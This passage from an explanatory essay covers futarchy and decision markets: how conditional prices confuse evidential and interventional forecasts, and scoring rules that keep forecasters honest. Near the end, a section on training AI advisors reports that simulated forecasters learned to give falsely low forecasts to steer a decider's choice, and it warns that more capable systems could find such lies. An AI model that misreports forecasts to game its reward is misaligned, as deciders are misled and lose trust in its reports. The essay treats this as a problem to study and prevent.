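These prices can mislead anyone who takes them as advice, such as the board of a similar firm or a new board without the old one's information. The original board loses nothing because it already knows the answer. Hanson built the original example as a worst case, and found the problem rare in other patterns of possible share values.

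*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) showed that the bias can arise even if nobody has secret information at the time of trading. In its example, voters choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while North Korea's leader threatens a nuclear attack. The example has seven equally likely states of the world. The leader stays in power in four of them, and each candidate wins two of those. Rebels overthrow him in the other three, of which Clinton wins one and Bush two. An attack happens in two of the four states where the leader stays in power and in none of the others. The choice of president has no effect on whether it happens.

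| | Clinton | Bush |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the candidate wins | 3 | 4 |
| States with a win and an attack | 1 | 1 |
| Evidential forecast of an attack | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Interventional forecast of an attack | 2/7 | 2/7 |

Every trader knows all of this, including that the election has no effect on the risk. The market still makes Clinton look more dangerous, because a Clinton victory is evidence that the leader has survived.

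A reader pointed out that if everyone knew before betting whether the leader had survived, the forecasts would be the same for both candidates, at one half if he had and zero if he had not. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade before the confounder becomes known and the decision is made afterward.

Oesterheld described the problem more generally in 2017, saying that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the contract for taking one box would have the higher price, so a futarchy would take one box. An evidentialist would approve of that choice, but in the election example the market's advice depends on a correlation that even most evidentialists would want to remove by finding out more about the rebellion.

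Moving the outcome further into the future helps with only one kind of error, reverse causation. If traders bet on a firm's share price six months after a dismissal, a fall in that price cannot have caused the dismissal, but the two could still share a cause. Suppose the chair is rumoured to hate the chief executive enough to wreck the firm. A dismissal would make the rumours more credible, so the contract conditional on dismissal would be cheap even if the successor were slightly better. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, concludes that careless conditional markets have "all the same problems as observational studies".

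One could adjust for confounders, as with observational data, by running a separate market for each combination of their values. Anders_H thought this was impractical because the number of markets grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no confounders would need 1,024 markets for each option, nearly all of which would end in refunds, and traders might not agree on what the confounders are. Anders_H preferred to have the authorities promise in advance that the market alone will determine the decision.

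### The scanned coin

In 2025 Dynomight argued that this promise is not enough. The argument starts with a bent coin. Suppose someone thinks it has a 40% chance of landing heads, so they value a contract that pays $1 for heads at 40 cents. After the sale, a laser scans the coin and a computer works out its true chance of heads. The bet goes ahead only if that chance is above 50%, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund.

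The contract is now worth more than 50 cents. For example, suppose the coin's true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The average is still 40%, but the bet goes ahead only if the chance is 60%, so the fair price is 60 cents.

Other traders' knowledge can have the same effect as the laser. Suppose the bet goes ahead only if the market closes above 50 cents, and that the market does so 80% of the time with the better coin and 20% of the time with the worse one. The buyer should then value the contract at 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 52 cents. If the closing price were unrelated to the coin, the value would be 40 cents again. So the more the other traders know, the further an honest bidder's price moves from what the bidder believes about the coin.

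### A sure 60% against a possible 59%

The distortion can also put the options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on both coins. When trading closes, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

Anyone who had to pick a coin straight away should pick A. But suppose people may find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, the price of its contract will rise, the organisers will flip the coin, and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, the price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Buying B's contract therefore offers a chance of profit with almost no risk of loss.

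The fair price of B is the probability that it is the heads coin, given that the organisers flip it. If the market always ended up with the right answer about B, the price would be $1. If it got B wrong 10% of the time, the price would be

(0.59 × 0.9) / (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93.

The organisers need only be about 4% more likely to flip B when it is the heads coin than when it is the tails coin for B to be worth more than A.

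The high early price would not lead to a bad decision in this case, because the decision comes later. The price misleads only people who treat it as a forecast for flipping B now. If traders learn what B is before the close, the chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, which is much better than flipping A at once.

### Why a different payout does not help

Dynomight also proved that no change in the payouts would make traders bid their true beliefs in a market like this. Let a trader pay x for a contract, let m be the closing price, and let y be the result that the option produces or would have produced. The payout can be any function f(x, m, y), provided that the trader gets x back whenever m is below some threshold c. The expected payout is then

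E[f] = x × P(m < c) + P(m ≥ c) × E[f(x, m, y) | m ≥ c].

A trader's bid does not depend on what the trader thinks would have happened in the cancelled cases. Suppose two traders agree that the market has a 50% chance of going ahead, and agree about everything that could happen if it does, including a 70% chance of heads. They disagree only about the cancelled cases, where one thinks the coin would have had a 10% chance of heads and the other thinks 50%. Their overall probabilities of heads are therefore 40% and 60%, yet under any payout function they have the same reason to buy at the same price, so their bids cannot show which trader holds which belief.

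The proof requires the two traders to agree on the full range of prices and results in the live cases. Dynomight at first assumed only that they expected the same average result, until a reader noticed that a payout could depend on more than the average. The proof also requires some chance of cancellation, and it allows the traders' beliefs about the cancelled cases to differ freely from their beliefs about the live ones. Those beliefs can no longer differ freely if the market cancels by lottery, which is why most proposed remedies involve randomisation.

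The theorem also considers only one market, and whether bids in it reveal a trader's overall probability. Someone choosing between two coins only needs to know which is better, and distorted prices could still rank them correctly. The theorem does not rule this out, so the case against relying on the ranking rests on examples like the trick coin.

### Bolton Bailey's experiment

Bolton Bailey turned the two coins into a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. According to the description Hanson quotes, Bailey announced that the true nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Although everyone knew the odds of both coins, traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%, far above coin A. Another user created extra markets on the two prices to try to correct them, but Manifold's newsletter reports that the gap remained.

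By the end of trading, after Bailey had revealed what coin B was, the prices reflected what flipping each coin would do. As the theory predicts, the price was wrong as an interventional forecast only until the information arrived. The formula above gives a price of 90% if traders see about a 14% chance that the wrong coin will be flipped, though they may also have wanted some return for tying up their play money.

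The newsletter objects that the test was artificial, since real voters never know the exact odds of a policy working and crucial facts don't arrive on a schedule. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which can distort elections without making democracy worthless. The objection about odds is weak, because exact odds made the distortion easy to see but the argument doesn't depend on them. The objection about timing is stronger, because the size of the bias depends on how much traders expect to learn before the decision. Bailey's market showed that people price refunds as the theory predicts, but it can't show how often real decisions resemble the trick coin.

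Manifold's users later tried a more favorable test, playing rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles committed to a move before traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors. Manifold played the move with the highest price and won 4–3. Random play would have won the match about half the time, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

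### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that the price of coin B was badly biased and that relying on it would be a mistake. But he argues that this bias occurs only when new information arrives after the market sets a price and somebody then uses that information to make the decision. If no information can arrive between the price and the decision, the bias disappears.

Hanson's remedies are all meant to prevent that order. People who know what the decision-makers know should be allowed to trade, or the decision-makers should publish what they know. The decision-makers should also announce the time of the decision just before it arrives, and measure prices over a short, publicly known period. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organisers could pay more for information just before that period, so that traders do not hold it back.

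In the chief-executive example, this would work if the price reflected what the board knows, because the two forecasts agree once traders know whether the firm is in trouble. But directors may not want the market to know that a large customer is leaving, and insider-trading rules may prevent them from betting on it. If they keep the secret and treat the market only as advice, they decide after the price is set, using information the traders lacked, which is the order Hanson warns against.

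Dynomight tried to show that the bias can last until the decision even if market prices determine that decision. In this version nobody knows when trading will end. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they close the market and flip the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, they reveal what coin B is. Otherwise trading continues.

The closing and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If the closing comes first, a contract on B pays 59 cents on average. If the revelation comes first, the contract pays $1 for a heads coin and returns its price U for a tails coin. So

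U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U),

which gives a price of about 74 cents. B therefore stays ahead of A, and if the market closes early the organisers flip the worse coin. With these numbers the mistake costs only one percentage point, but it could be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would give a price of about 62 cents, and the organisers would still flip it ahead of a coin with a 60% chance.

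Hanson's answer is to run a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. A contract on flipping B today then pays out only if the organisers choose B today, before they learn anything more. It is worth 59 cents, and the contract on A is worth 60 cents. If the organisers are sure to learn what B is before they have to choose, waiting is worth about 84 cents, so the prices correctly favour waiting.

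This solves the problem as Dynomight posed it, but a board that might act on any day of a month would need a new set of three contracts every day. Each set would attract fewer traders, and most of the bets would end in refunds.

### When a bid settles the decision

Other defenders of futarchy think the coin argument fails for options that are about to win. Suppose a coin probably has a 40% chance of heads, and the market will flip it if the price closes above 50 cents. Paying 45 cents makes sense, because the price will pass 50 only if other people have learned something favorable about the coin. But a trader who raises the price from 49 to 51 cents can't reason this way, because their own bid has caused the flip. A trader who did this by accident just before the close, and still believed the chance of heads was 40%, should sell at once.

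On this view, the bias mostly affects options that are unlikely to be chosen. One commenter imagined a market in cancer treatments where scans have a 1% chance of showing that amputating the patient's left leg is the best treatment. A contract on amputation could trade at a high price before the scans, because buyers expect a refund if the scans don't favor it. But if amputation came close to being chosen without a scan to support it, traders would sell, because they would no longer be sure of the refund. The prices would then be poor forecasts for most treatments, but the treatment with the highest price at the close might still be the best one.

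Dynomight accepts part of this. A trader who knows that theirs is the last bid also knows whether the bet will go ahead, so they have good reason to bid what they believe. But if only the last bids are honest, everyone has a reason to wait, and a market is supposed to combine the opinions of many people who trade at different times. The defence also has limits in the case with the random closing date. A trader who pushes coin B past coin A at 60 cents in that case is not making a mistake, because the possibility of a later refund still protects them and the contract is worth 74 cents even after the push.

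Another defence is that real decision-makers do not follow markets perfectly. They sometimes act on a whim, which partly separates the action from its usual causes, as a deliberate lottery would. This helps less if the whims are themselves related to the outcome. A board that dismisses its chief executive after a quarrel, for example, may have quarrelled because the firm was in trouble. Unless the bets pay out only when the lottery decides, even a true lottery has little effect if it is mixed with ordinary decisions, as the example of the firms with concealed frauds showed.

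### Can traders create the confounder themselves?

In the examples so far, the hidden fact is about the thing being chosen or the people who choose. Some critics argue that a market can produce decision selection bias without either kind of hidden fact. They imagine a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do the country slightly more harm than good. But traders might believe that the market would approve such a waste only if the economy were strong. They would then treat approval as a sign of a strong economy, and price the contract for approving the statue above the one for rejecting it.

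For example, suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each is equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 1. If the market approves the statue 60% of the time in good times and 40% of the time in bad times, the fair prices are

- approval: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 1 = 79
- rejection: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

A conditional market can also reject a useful policy. Suppose a bailout would add 5 to welfare, but traders expect the market to approve it 40% of the time in good times and 60% in bad times. Expected welfare is then 75 given approval and 80 given rejection, so the market rejects the bailout.

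The critics think such beliefs could sustain themselves. If traders expect approval of the bull to go with good times, those with good news about the economy will buy the approval contract and make approval more likely. The belief also lets traders with private news about the economy put most of their money on the likelier contract, instead of having to bet on both knowing that one bet will be refunded. Economists call an outcome that depends on an arbitrary shared belief a sunspot equilibrium.

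Hanson's conditions seem to remove much of this. The calculation assumes a link between approval and the economy, but under a strict rule that the higher price wins, prices of 79 and 70 would make approval certain. Approval would then be no evidence about the economy, and its contract would be worth only 74, the average across good and bad times less the cost of the statue. The link can last only if traders are unsure which option will win and the result depends on facts about the economy not yet reflected in the price. This is the same order Hanson describes, with information arriving between the price and the decision, except that here the information is what other traders know.

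The main disagreement, then, is about whether traders' private knowledge reaches the price before the decision. The critics concede that the bias is small when everybody is well informed about the economy. But they point out that markets are most useful when knowledge is scattered among many people, which is also when each trader has the most to learn from how the market closes. A short, well-advertised closing period might bring out most of that knowledge, but nobody has shown that it would.

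Hanson's conditions also do not rule out every pricing error. Suppose approval of the bull looks certain, and the old belief keeps the rejection contract at 70 when it should be worth 75. A trader who buys a few rejection contracts will almost surely get a refund, so there is no profit in correcting the price. Only someone with enough money to push the rejection price above the approval price could make the bets count, and would then profit. Among small traders, a false belief about the losing option can therefore survive even after all the news is out. Forecasts for actions that a decider never takes have the same problem.

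Refunds weaken the incentive to correct prices in less extreme cases too. Manifold's newsletter gives the example of a market on whether a candidate would start a war by 2030 if elected. If the candidate has an even chance of losing, a trader who spots an error has an even chance of earning nothing for several years, while a savings account might pay 4% a year.

### Ford's markets in car features

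Real-world evidence of the bias is scarce because few organisations have run conditional markets on decisions and published the results. The car maker Ford ran such markets in the mid-2000s, with employees betting on whether possible new features would reach a required level of customer interest if Ford tested them in conventional market research. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied the data and found that prices were roughly right for the features that traded high but far too high for the rest. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level.

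Some critics of futarchy suspect that its markets suffer from decision selection bias. An employee might think an in-car vacuum cleaner was a silly idea, but also that Ford would pay to test it only if managers knew something in its favour. The employee would then be willing to pay more for the contract on the vacuum cleaner.

This explanation does not quite fit. A conditional price that allows for what the managers know should still be right, on average, about the features they go on to test. If the features were tested and failed, the traders were too optimistic. Selection can explain the pattern only if many of the apparent failures were features Ford never tested. That is possible, because Ford later told the researchers that it had not shown some features to customers and might have cancelled those bets instead of paying zero. If so, the prices could have been accurate about tested features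 and looked too high only because the records counted untested ones as failures. The data cannot separate this from ordinary optimism. Partway through, Ford also stopped settling the markets based on its research, because the payouts would have revealed to traders which features it had tested and how well they did.

### Decision markets in use

Most of the decision markets now in use belong to cryptocurrency projects, which their members govern by voting with tokens. The largest provider is MetaDAO. For each proposal, people trade the project's token in one market that counts only if the proposal passes and another that counts only if it fails. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, the proposal passes automatically if the token's average price over days or weeks of trading is at least 3% higher in the first market than in the second. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*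 counted at least a dozen teams with active proposals. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* records six projects raising money through MetaDAO in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each previous quarter.

Bankless reports that one conditional market led MetaDAO to destroy some of its own tokens against its team's wishes, and that another led a fund called mtnCapital to close and return its holders' money. It is hard to tell whether these were good decisions, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

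MetaDAO's rule meets one of Hanson's conditions, since the price determines the decision. The long averaging period works against another. Averaging makes the result harder to swing with a last-minute purchase, but it also includes prices from days when traders still expected to learn more, and the coin experiment showed that such prices are unreliable. The 3% margin protects only against biases smaller than 3%.

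A token's price is also an unusual measure of success because approving a proposal can raise the price by making investors more confident. That confidence is a real effect of the approval, and a holder who wants to sell may care only about the price. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can exploit this to make the "pass" price exceed the "fail" price without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that such a system cannot yet run safely without human reviewers to screen proposals.

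GnosisDAO, another cryptocurrency organisation, has approved a nine-month trial of purely advisory markets. *GIP-145*, the proposal by kas.eth, describes a small panel beside each official vote that shows the token's price if the vote passes and its price if the vote fails. The panel labels the percentage difference between the two prices "impact". Members can see the prices while the vote is still open and may learn more before they vote, which is the order of events that Hanson advises against. The figure is a difference between two evidential forecasts, but a member who takes the label literally will read it as an interventional forecast.

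Markets on randomised experiments avoid the problem, because chance decides who gets the treatment. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* scores two such markets, on self-experiments with vitamin D and with dividing work into timed sessions. The figure in the title would move even odds to about 64 to 36, but the post calls the calculation bad statistical practice.

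## Can forecasters be paid to give interventional forecasts that decide what is done?

Conditional markets can mislead because traders allow for what the decision will reveal. Forecasts can also go wrong when the decision reveals nothing. If a forecaster's report determines the decision, it also determines which forecast the decider can later check, and the forecaster can profit from that.

Suppose a decider can try option A, which would succeed with probability 0.6, or option B, which would succeed with probability 0.1. One forecaster knows both numbers, and there is no confounder. The decider takes the option with the higher forecast and charges the forecaster the Brier penalty on that forecast. If the forecaster reports both probabilities truthfully, the decider takes A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.05 for A and the true 0.1 for B,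 the decider takes B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, because the false forecast for A is never scored.

The forecaster can profit by lying about the option that the decider will never test, but not by overstating B's probability. To get B chosen that way, the forecaster would have to give it a probability above 0.6, and the expected penalty would be at least 0.34.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in a market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses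 wind, and the trader earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays for the correction. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

### Othman and Sandholm's result

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decider always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty about every option strictly the best policy for a single forecaster. Two forecasters who disagree only about an option that the decider won't take have the same expected score for any report, so the score gives them no incentive to report different forecasts. Dynomight's theorem about cancelled bets relies on a similar lack of incentive.

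A decider might ask only that the forecaster get the best option chosen and forecast that one honestly. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that Othman and Sandholm showed that symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike, can't achieve this either. The Brier score is symmetric because its penalties would be the same if success and failure swapped places. A rule that pays more for success can achieve the more modest aim, but the decider then has to say in advance how good each outcome is.

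### Dividing the score by the probability of the choice

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive for honesty by having the decider choose by lottery. Let φ(a) be the probability that the decider takes option a after seeing the forecasts. Every option must have some chance, however small. If the lottery picks a, the forecaster receives s(a)/φ(a), where s(a) is an ordinary proper score for the forecast about a. The expected payment is

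Σ_a φ(a) × E[s(a)] / φ(a) = Σ_a E[s(a)].

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the decider could try every option and grade every forecast. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by influencing the choice.

The table shows the expected penalties for the forecaster who knows that A has a 0.6 chance and B a 0.1 chance. In the last two rows, the decider takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time.

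| How the decider chooses and scores | Truth | Saying 0.05 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast, ordinary Brier penalty | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90/10 lottery, ordinary Brier penalty | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| 90/10 lottery, penalty divided by φ | 0.33 | 0.63 |

A lottery alone still leaves the lie profitable. It stops paying only once the decider also divides the penalty by φ.

Chen and colleagues compare the decider to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones count for more. The decider doesn't need to fix the odds in advance, as long as forecasters trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen. This method makes honesty the best strategy for each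 forecast taken by itself, but a trader who plans to trade again may still gain by misleading the others and correcting them later.

The same division can remove confounding if φ is the probability that the decider used in each case. Suppose the boards in the chief-executive example decided by lottery, with an 80% chance of replacement at troubled firms and a 20% chance at healthy ones. Each of the 400 replacements at troubled firms then counts 1/0.8, or 1.25, times, and each of the 100 at healthy firms counts five times. Both groups have a total weight of 500, and the weighted survival rate is 0.725. A forecaster who cannot tell which firms are in trouble would therefore do best by reporting the interventional forecast. But this works only if boards actually decide by lottery and record the odds.

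### What the lottery costs

The decider must sometimes take an option that looks worse, which lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 with the 90/10 lottery. Making the worse option rarer reduces this loss but increases the payment due when that option is picked. If the lottery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking B, a forecaster who honestly gives B a 0.1 chance of success will owe 10 if B is picked and fails, and 810 if it is picked and succeeds. An ordinary Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment, but many people would misreport their forecasts to avoid owing so much.

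Deciders may also be unable to keep the promise. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. A hospital might promise to withhold an effective drug from one patient in 100, then refuse once a patient is picked. If forecasters expect the refusal, they have no reason to be honest about what would happen without the drug.

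Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the scheme into contracts that people can trade. A contract pays 1/φ dollars if the lottery picks the action and the outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund. If there is a 10% chance that the lottery picks replacing the chief executive, the contract pays $10 when the firm replaces its chief executive and survives. It is worth 0.1 × 0.725 × $10, or 72.5 cents, so its price in dollars is the interventional forecast. Buyers can lose only what they paid, but the organisers may owe large sums when the lottery picks an unlikely action.

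Another possibility is to avoid the lottery by grading forecasts against something other than the observed outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose mechanisms that use proxies instead. These let the decider always take the option that looks best, but the forecasts can be only as good as the proxies.

### Randomising a few decisions

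Some defenders of futarchy, including Hanson, have suggested deciding a small share of cases at random and otherwise running conditional markets as usual. Without reweighting, this hardly changes the prices. If coin flips settle 5% of the chief-executive decisions and boards make the rest as before, troubled firms replace their chief executive 78.5% of the time instead of 80%, and healthy firms 21.5% instead of 20%. The evidential forecast for replacement rises from 0.59 to 0.785 × 0.50 + 0.215 × 0.95, or about 0.597, and the forecast for keeping the chief executive falls from 0.80 to about 0.79. Coin flips would have to settle about 74% of the decisions before replacement had the higher forecast.

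*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay critical of decision markets, gives the general rule that making a share ε of decisions at random weakens the link between the decision and the hidden facts by only that share.

Organisers can do much better by settling bets only on the random decisions and refunding the rest. A replacement decided by a coin flip is no evidence of hidden trouble, so a contract settled only in those cases is worth 72.5 cents. The board can use that price for the other 95% of decisions.

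### Does this make manipulation cheap?

The same essay objects that such prices would be for sale. In its example, a government will award a contract either to Pork, Inc. or to a better firm with less money. Bets settle only in the 1% of cases that a coin flip decides. In the other 99%, officials pick the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. If Pork keeps its own price higher, it wins the contract in 79.2% of all cases through the officials' choice, but its bets count only in the 0.5% of cases where the coin picks it. If B is the value of the contract to Pork and L is the money it stands to lose, its expected gain is

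0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.005 × L.

This is positive as long as L is less than about 160 times B. Outsiders could profit by betting against Pork, but they would have to tie up similar sums for the same 0.5% chance that their bets count.

The figure of 160 is too high because officials would choose Pork 20% of the time even if its price were lower. Allowing for that reduces the limit to about 119 times B, which is still more than enough to dominate most markets.

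Faster refunds would help the outsiders. Suppose a trader who puts up a dollar against Pork can expect to make 20 cents if the bet settles. The bet has a 0.5% chance of settling, so the expected profit is a tenth of a cent. The dollar would earn that much in about nine days in a savings account at 4% a year. If the organisers flip the coin as soon as trading closes, they can refund most bets well before then.

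A stronger answer is to replace the refunds with larger payouts, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts. A contract on Pork would pay $200 if the coin picked Pork and the project went well, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the contract is worth 50 cents and Pork buys enough to hold the price at 70 cents. Pork then loses an average of 20 cents per contract, compared with a tenth of a cent under the refund scheme. Both the cost of manipulation and the reward for correcting it become 200 times as large. The organisers would need enough money to cover the occasional $200 payouts. They could also forbid bidders to trade, though this is hard to enforce if accounts are anonymous.

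The essay goes further and claims that no payout scheme can both reveal the effects of policies and let anyone act on them. The Pork example shows only that a forecaster with a stake in the decision may be willing to pay to influence it. A trader with no stake in the contract loses nothing by pricing the random cases correctly, whatever officials do with the price.

The two markets on randomised self-experiments mentioned earlier are a small real example of people trading on such questions, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a firm could win a large contract by moving the price.

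### Paying for a recommendation

A decider who only wants to know what to do can avoid the lottery by giving the advisor a share of the results. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payment schemes for an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its result, when the decider always follows the recommendation. One of the simplest pays

m × y − m²/2,

where m is the expert's forecast of how valuable the result will be and y is its actual value. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the recommended option succeeds with probability q, the expected payment is mq − m²/2. This is highest when m equals q, where it comes to q²/2. The expert can therefore expect 0.18 for recommending A and forecasting 0.6, but only 0.005 for recommending B and forecasting 0.1. The Brier penalty favoured B because its failure was easy to predict, whereas this scheme favours the option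 more likely to succeed.

The payment works like a sale of shares in the project. Each share costs more than the last, and the expert keeps buying until the next one costs more than they think it is worth. The number of shares bought shows what the expert thinks the project will yield, and owning them gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme of this kind can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended option, but not about other features of its results. For example, a board that values only profit could not also pay for an honest estimate of the risk of bankruptcy, because any reward for its accuracy would give the expert a reason to recommend options whose bankruptcy risk is easy to predict.

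The scheme can handle facts that the board doesn't share with the expert. The expert submits a recommendation for each possible situation, such as "replace the chief executive if the firm is in trouble" with a forecast of 0.50, and "replace if it is healthy" with a forecast of 0.95. The board follows the recommendation that applies, and trouble hidden from the expert no longer distorts the forecasts.

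The rules are more restrictive when there are several experts. In general, no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so the board cannot let them bet against the project as they could in an ordinary market. The board also cannot pay experts in proportion to how much their reports change its mind, and an expert whose information turns out to be useless may still earn something.

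### Experts with a stake in the decision

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers an expert who cares which option the decider takes. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the town rents it.

Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.4, the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 0.5, and the forecaster gets a $20 kickback if the hall is rented. The mayor pays $100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. An honest forecast earns $76 on average, while a forecast just above 0.5 earns about $95, including the kickback. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which offsets the forecaster's stake in the decision so that the total payoff again works like a proper score. Here the mayor could pay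 an extra $20 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park. An honest forecast would then earn $96 on average, about $1 more than a forecast just above 0.5.

This requires the mayor to know the size of the kickback. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows it only roughly, the forecaster may lie, but only by a limited amount. In this example, a report that is wrong by 0.1 costs the forecaster $1 on average, and one that is wrong by 0.2 costs $4. If the mayor underestimates the kickback by $1, the forecaster will not misstate the forecast by more than 0.1. Higher payments for accuracy would lower this limit. The rule does not solve Othman and Sandholm's problem, because the mayor will find out whether it rained whichever venue the town uses.

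### Making two forecasters compete

In Hudson's solution, which grew out of earlier work with Johannes Treutlein, the decider asks two forecasters about every option and rewards each with their own score minus the other's. The decider believes the more favourable forecast for each option, then takes the option that looks best. This requires neither a lottery nor a measure of how good each outcome is.

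If both forecasters honestly report 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the decider takes A and each scores zero. If one of them instead reports 0.05 for A, the decider still believes the other's 0.6 and takes A, and the liar scores about 0.30 worse than the rival. If both report 0.05 for A, the decider takes B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.30 by reporting honestly. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chances to 0.7 gets B chosen but scores 0.36 worse than a rival who reported 0.1.

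A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decider towards an option that is easy to forecast, because it is equally easy for the rival. Hudson proves that when both forecasters know the true probabilities, the decider gets the best option and an honest forecast for it in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of reports where neither forecaster could do better by changing only their own. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for the options not taken may still be wrong, though a large enough error would give the rival a reason to get that option chosen and expose the error.

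The assumption that both forecasters know the same things matters. Suppose the first knows that A has a 0.6 chance and B a 0.1 chance, while the second honestly believes 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B. If the first tells the truth, the decider takes A, and the first wins by 0.25², or about 0.06. If the first says 0.30 for A and is honest about B, the decider sees 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B, and takes B. The first then wins by 0.30², or 0.09. A forecaster who can guess the rival's mistakes may therefore steer the decider towards the action the rival is more wrong about.

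Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight options and eight outcomes, using training that accounted for how each forecast affected the choice. With an ordinary score, the networks became more accurate about whichever option the decider took, but less accurate about the options overall, and the decider's results stopped improving. With a zero-sum score, accuracy improved across the options and the decider's results kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

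### Which schemes could train an AI advisor?

Developers could use any of these scores as a reward in training, but a learning system does not always find the lie that theory predicts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained simple simulated forecasters to judge which of two urns was the better type from balls drawn from them. When the decider chose by a 90/10 lottery and divided the scores by φ, the forecasters learned to report accurately. When the decider always took the urn with the higher forecast, some learned to give one urn a falsely low forecast, but many stayed honest even though lying would have earned a higher score. Small lies often don't change the decider's choice, so a system that learns in small steps may never reach a lie large enough to change it. More capable systems could be better at finding such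 a lie.

Reweighting suits an advisor that makes many small, reversible choices, such as which reminder letter a clinic should send. The clinic can record the probability of each choice and learn from thousands of results. Boards replace their chief executives too rarely and at too high a cost to train an advisor this way. Hudson notes that very unlikely options would also require very large amounts of training data.

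Rewarding an advisor for its recommendations is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take actions that earn a high reward. Developers have to score every outcome, and the advisor will aim for a high score even if the score leaves out something the user cares about. A compensation rule would be harder to apply, because developers would have to know how much the system values each decision for its own sake.

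Zero-sum scoring can use two forecasts from the same model, which makes it more likely that both are based on the same information. But it removes only the incentive to steer the decision, not the confounding. If developers trained two copies of an advisor on the records of boards that chose for private reasons, a copy that gave the interventional forecast of 0.725 for replacement would still lose on average to one that forecast 0.59. Developers therefore have to train on cases in which the decision depended only on the forecasts and chance.

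Hudson shows how to combine competition with a limited lottery. The decider randomises only among options that would be acceptable if the true probabilities were known, which gives the two forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options. The decider therefore never has to risk a catastrophic option to keep the forecasters honest. The proof again assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the method works outside small artificial problems. Brown and McCormick (2026) tried to build a market-based system for group reasoning in *Carroll Mechanisms*, and they still describe using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

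## What if the forecast itself changes the outcome?

A forecast can influence which option a decider takes, and sometimes it also changes what each option would achieve. Suppose a board publishes its advisor's forecast that the firm has a 72.5% chance of survival with a new chief executive. Lenders who had expected 65% may then offer better terms, which makes the firm more likely to survive than forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction.

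Suppose each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds the lenders' expectation adds half a point to the chance of survival. Then P(survival | do(replace)) is 0.725 if the board keeps the forecast private, while P(survival | do(replace, publish 0.725)) is 0.7625. Both are interventional forecasts, but for different interventions. An advisor therefore has to make clear whether its forecast is for the action alone or also assumes that other people read the forecast.

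### Self-consistent forecasts

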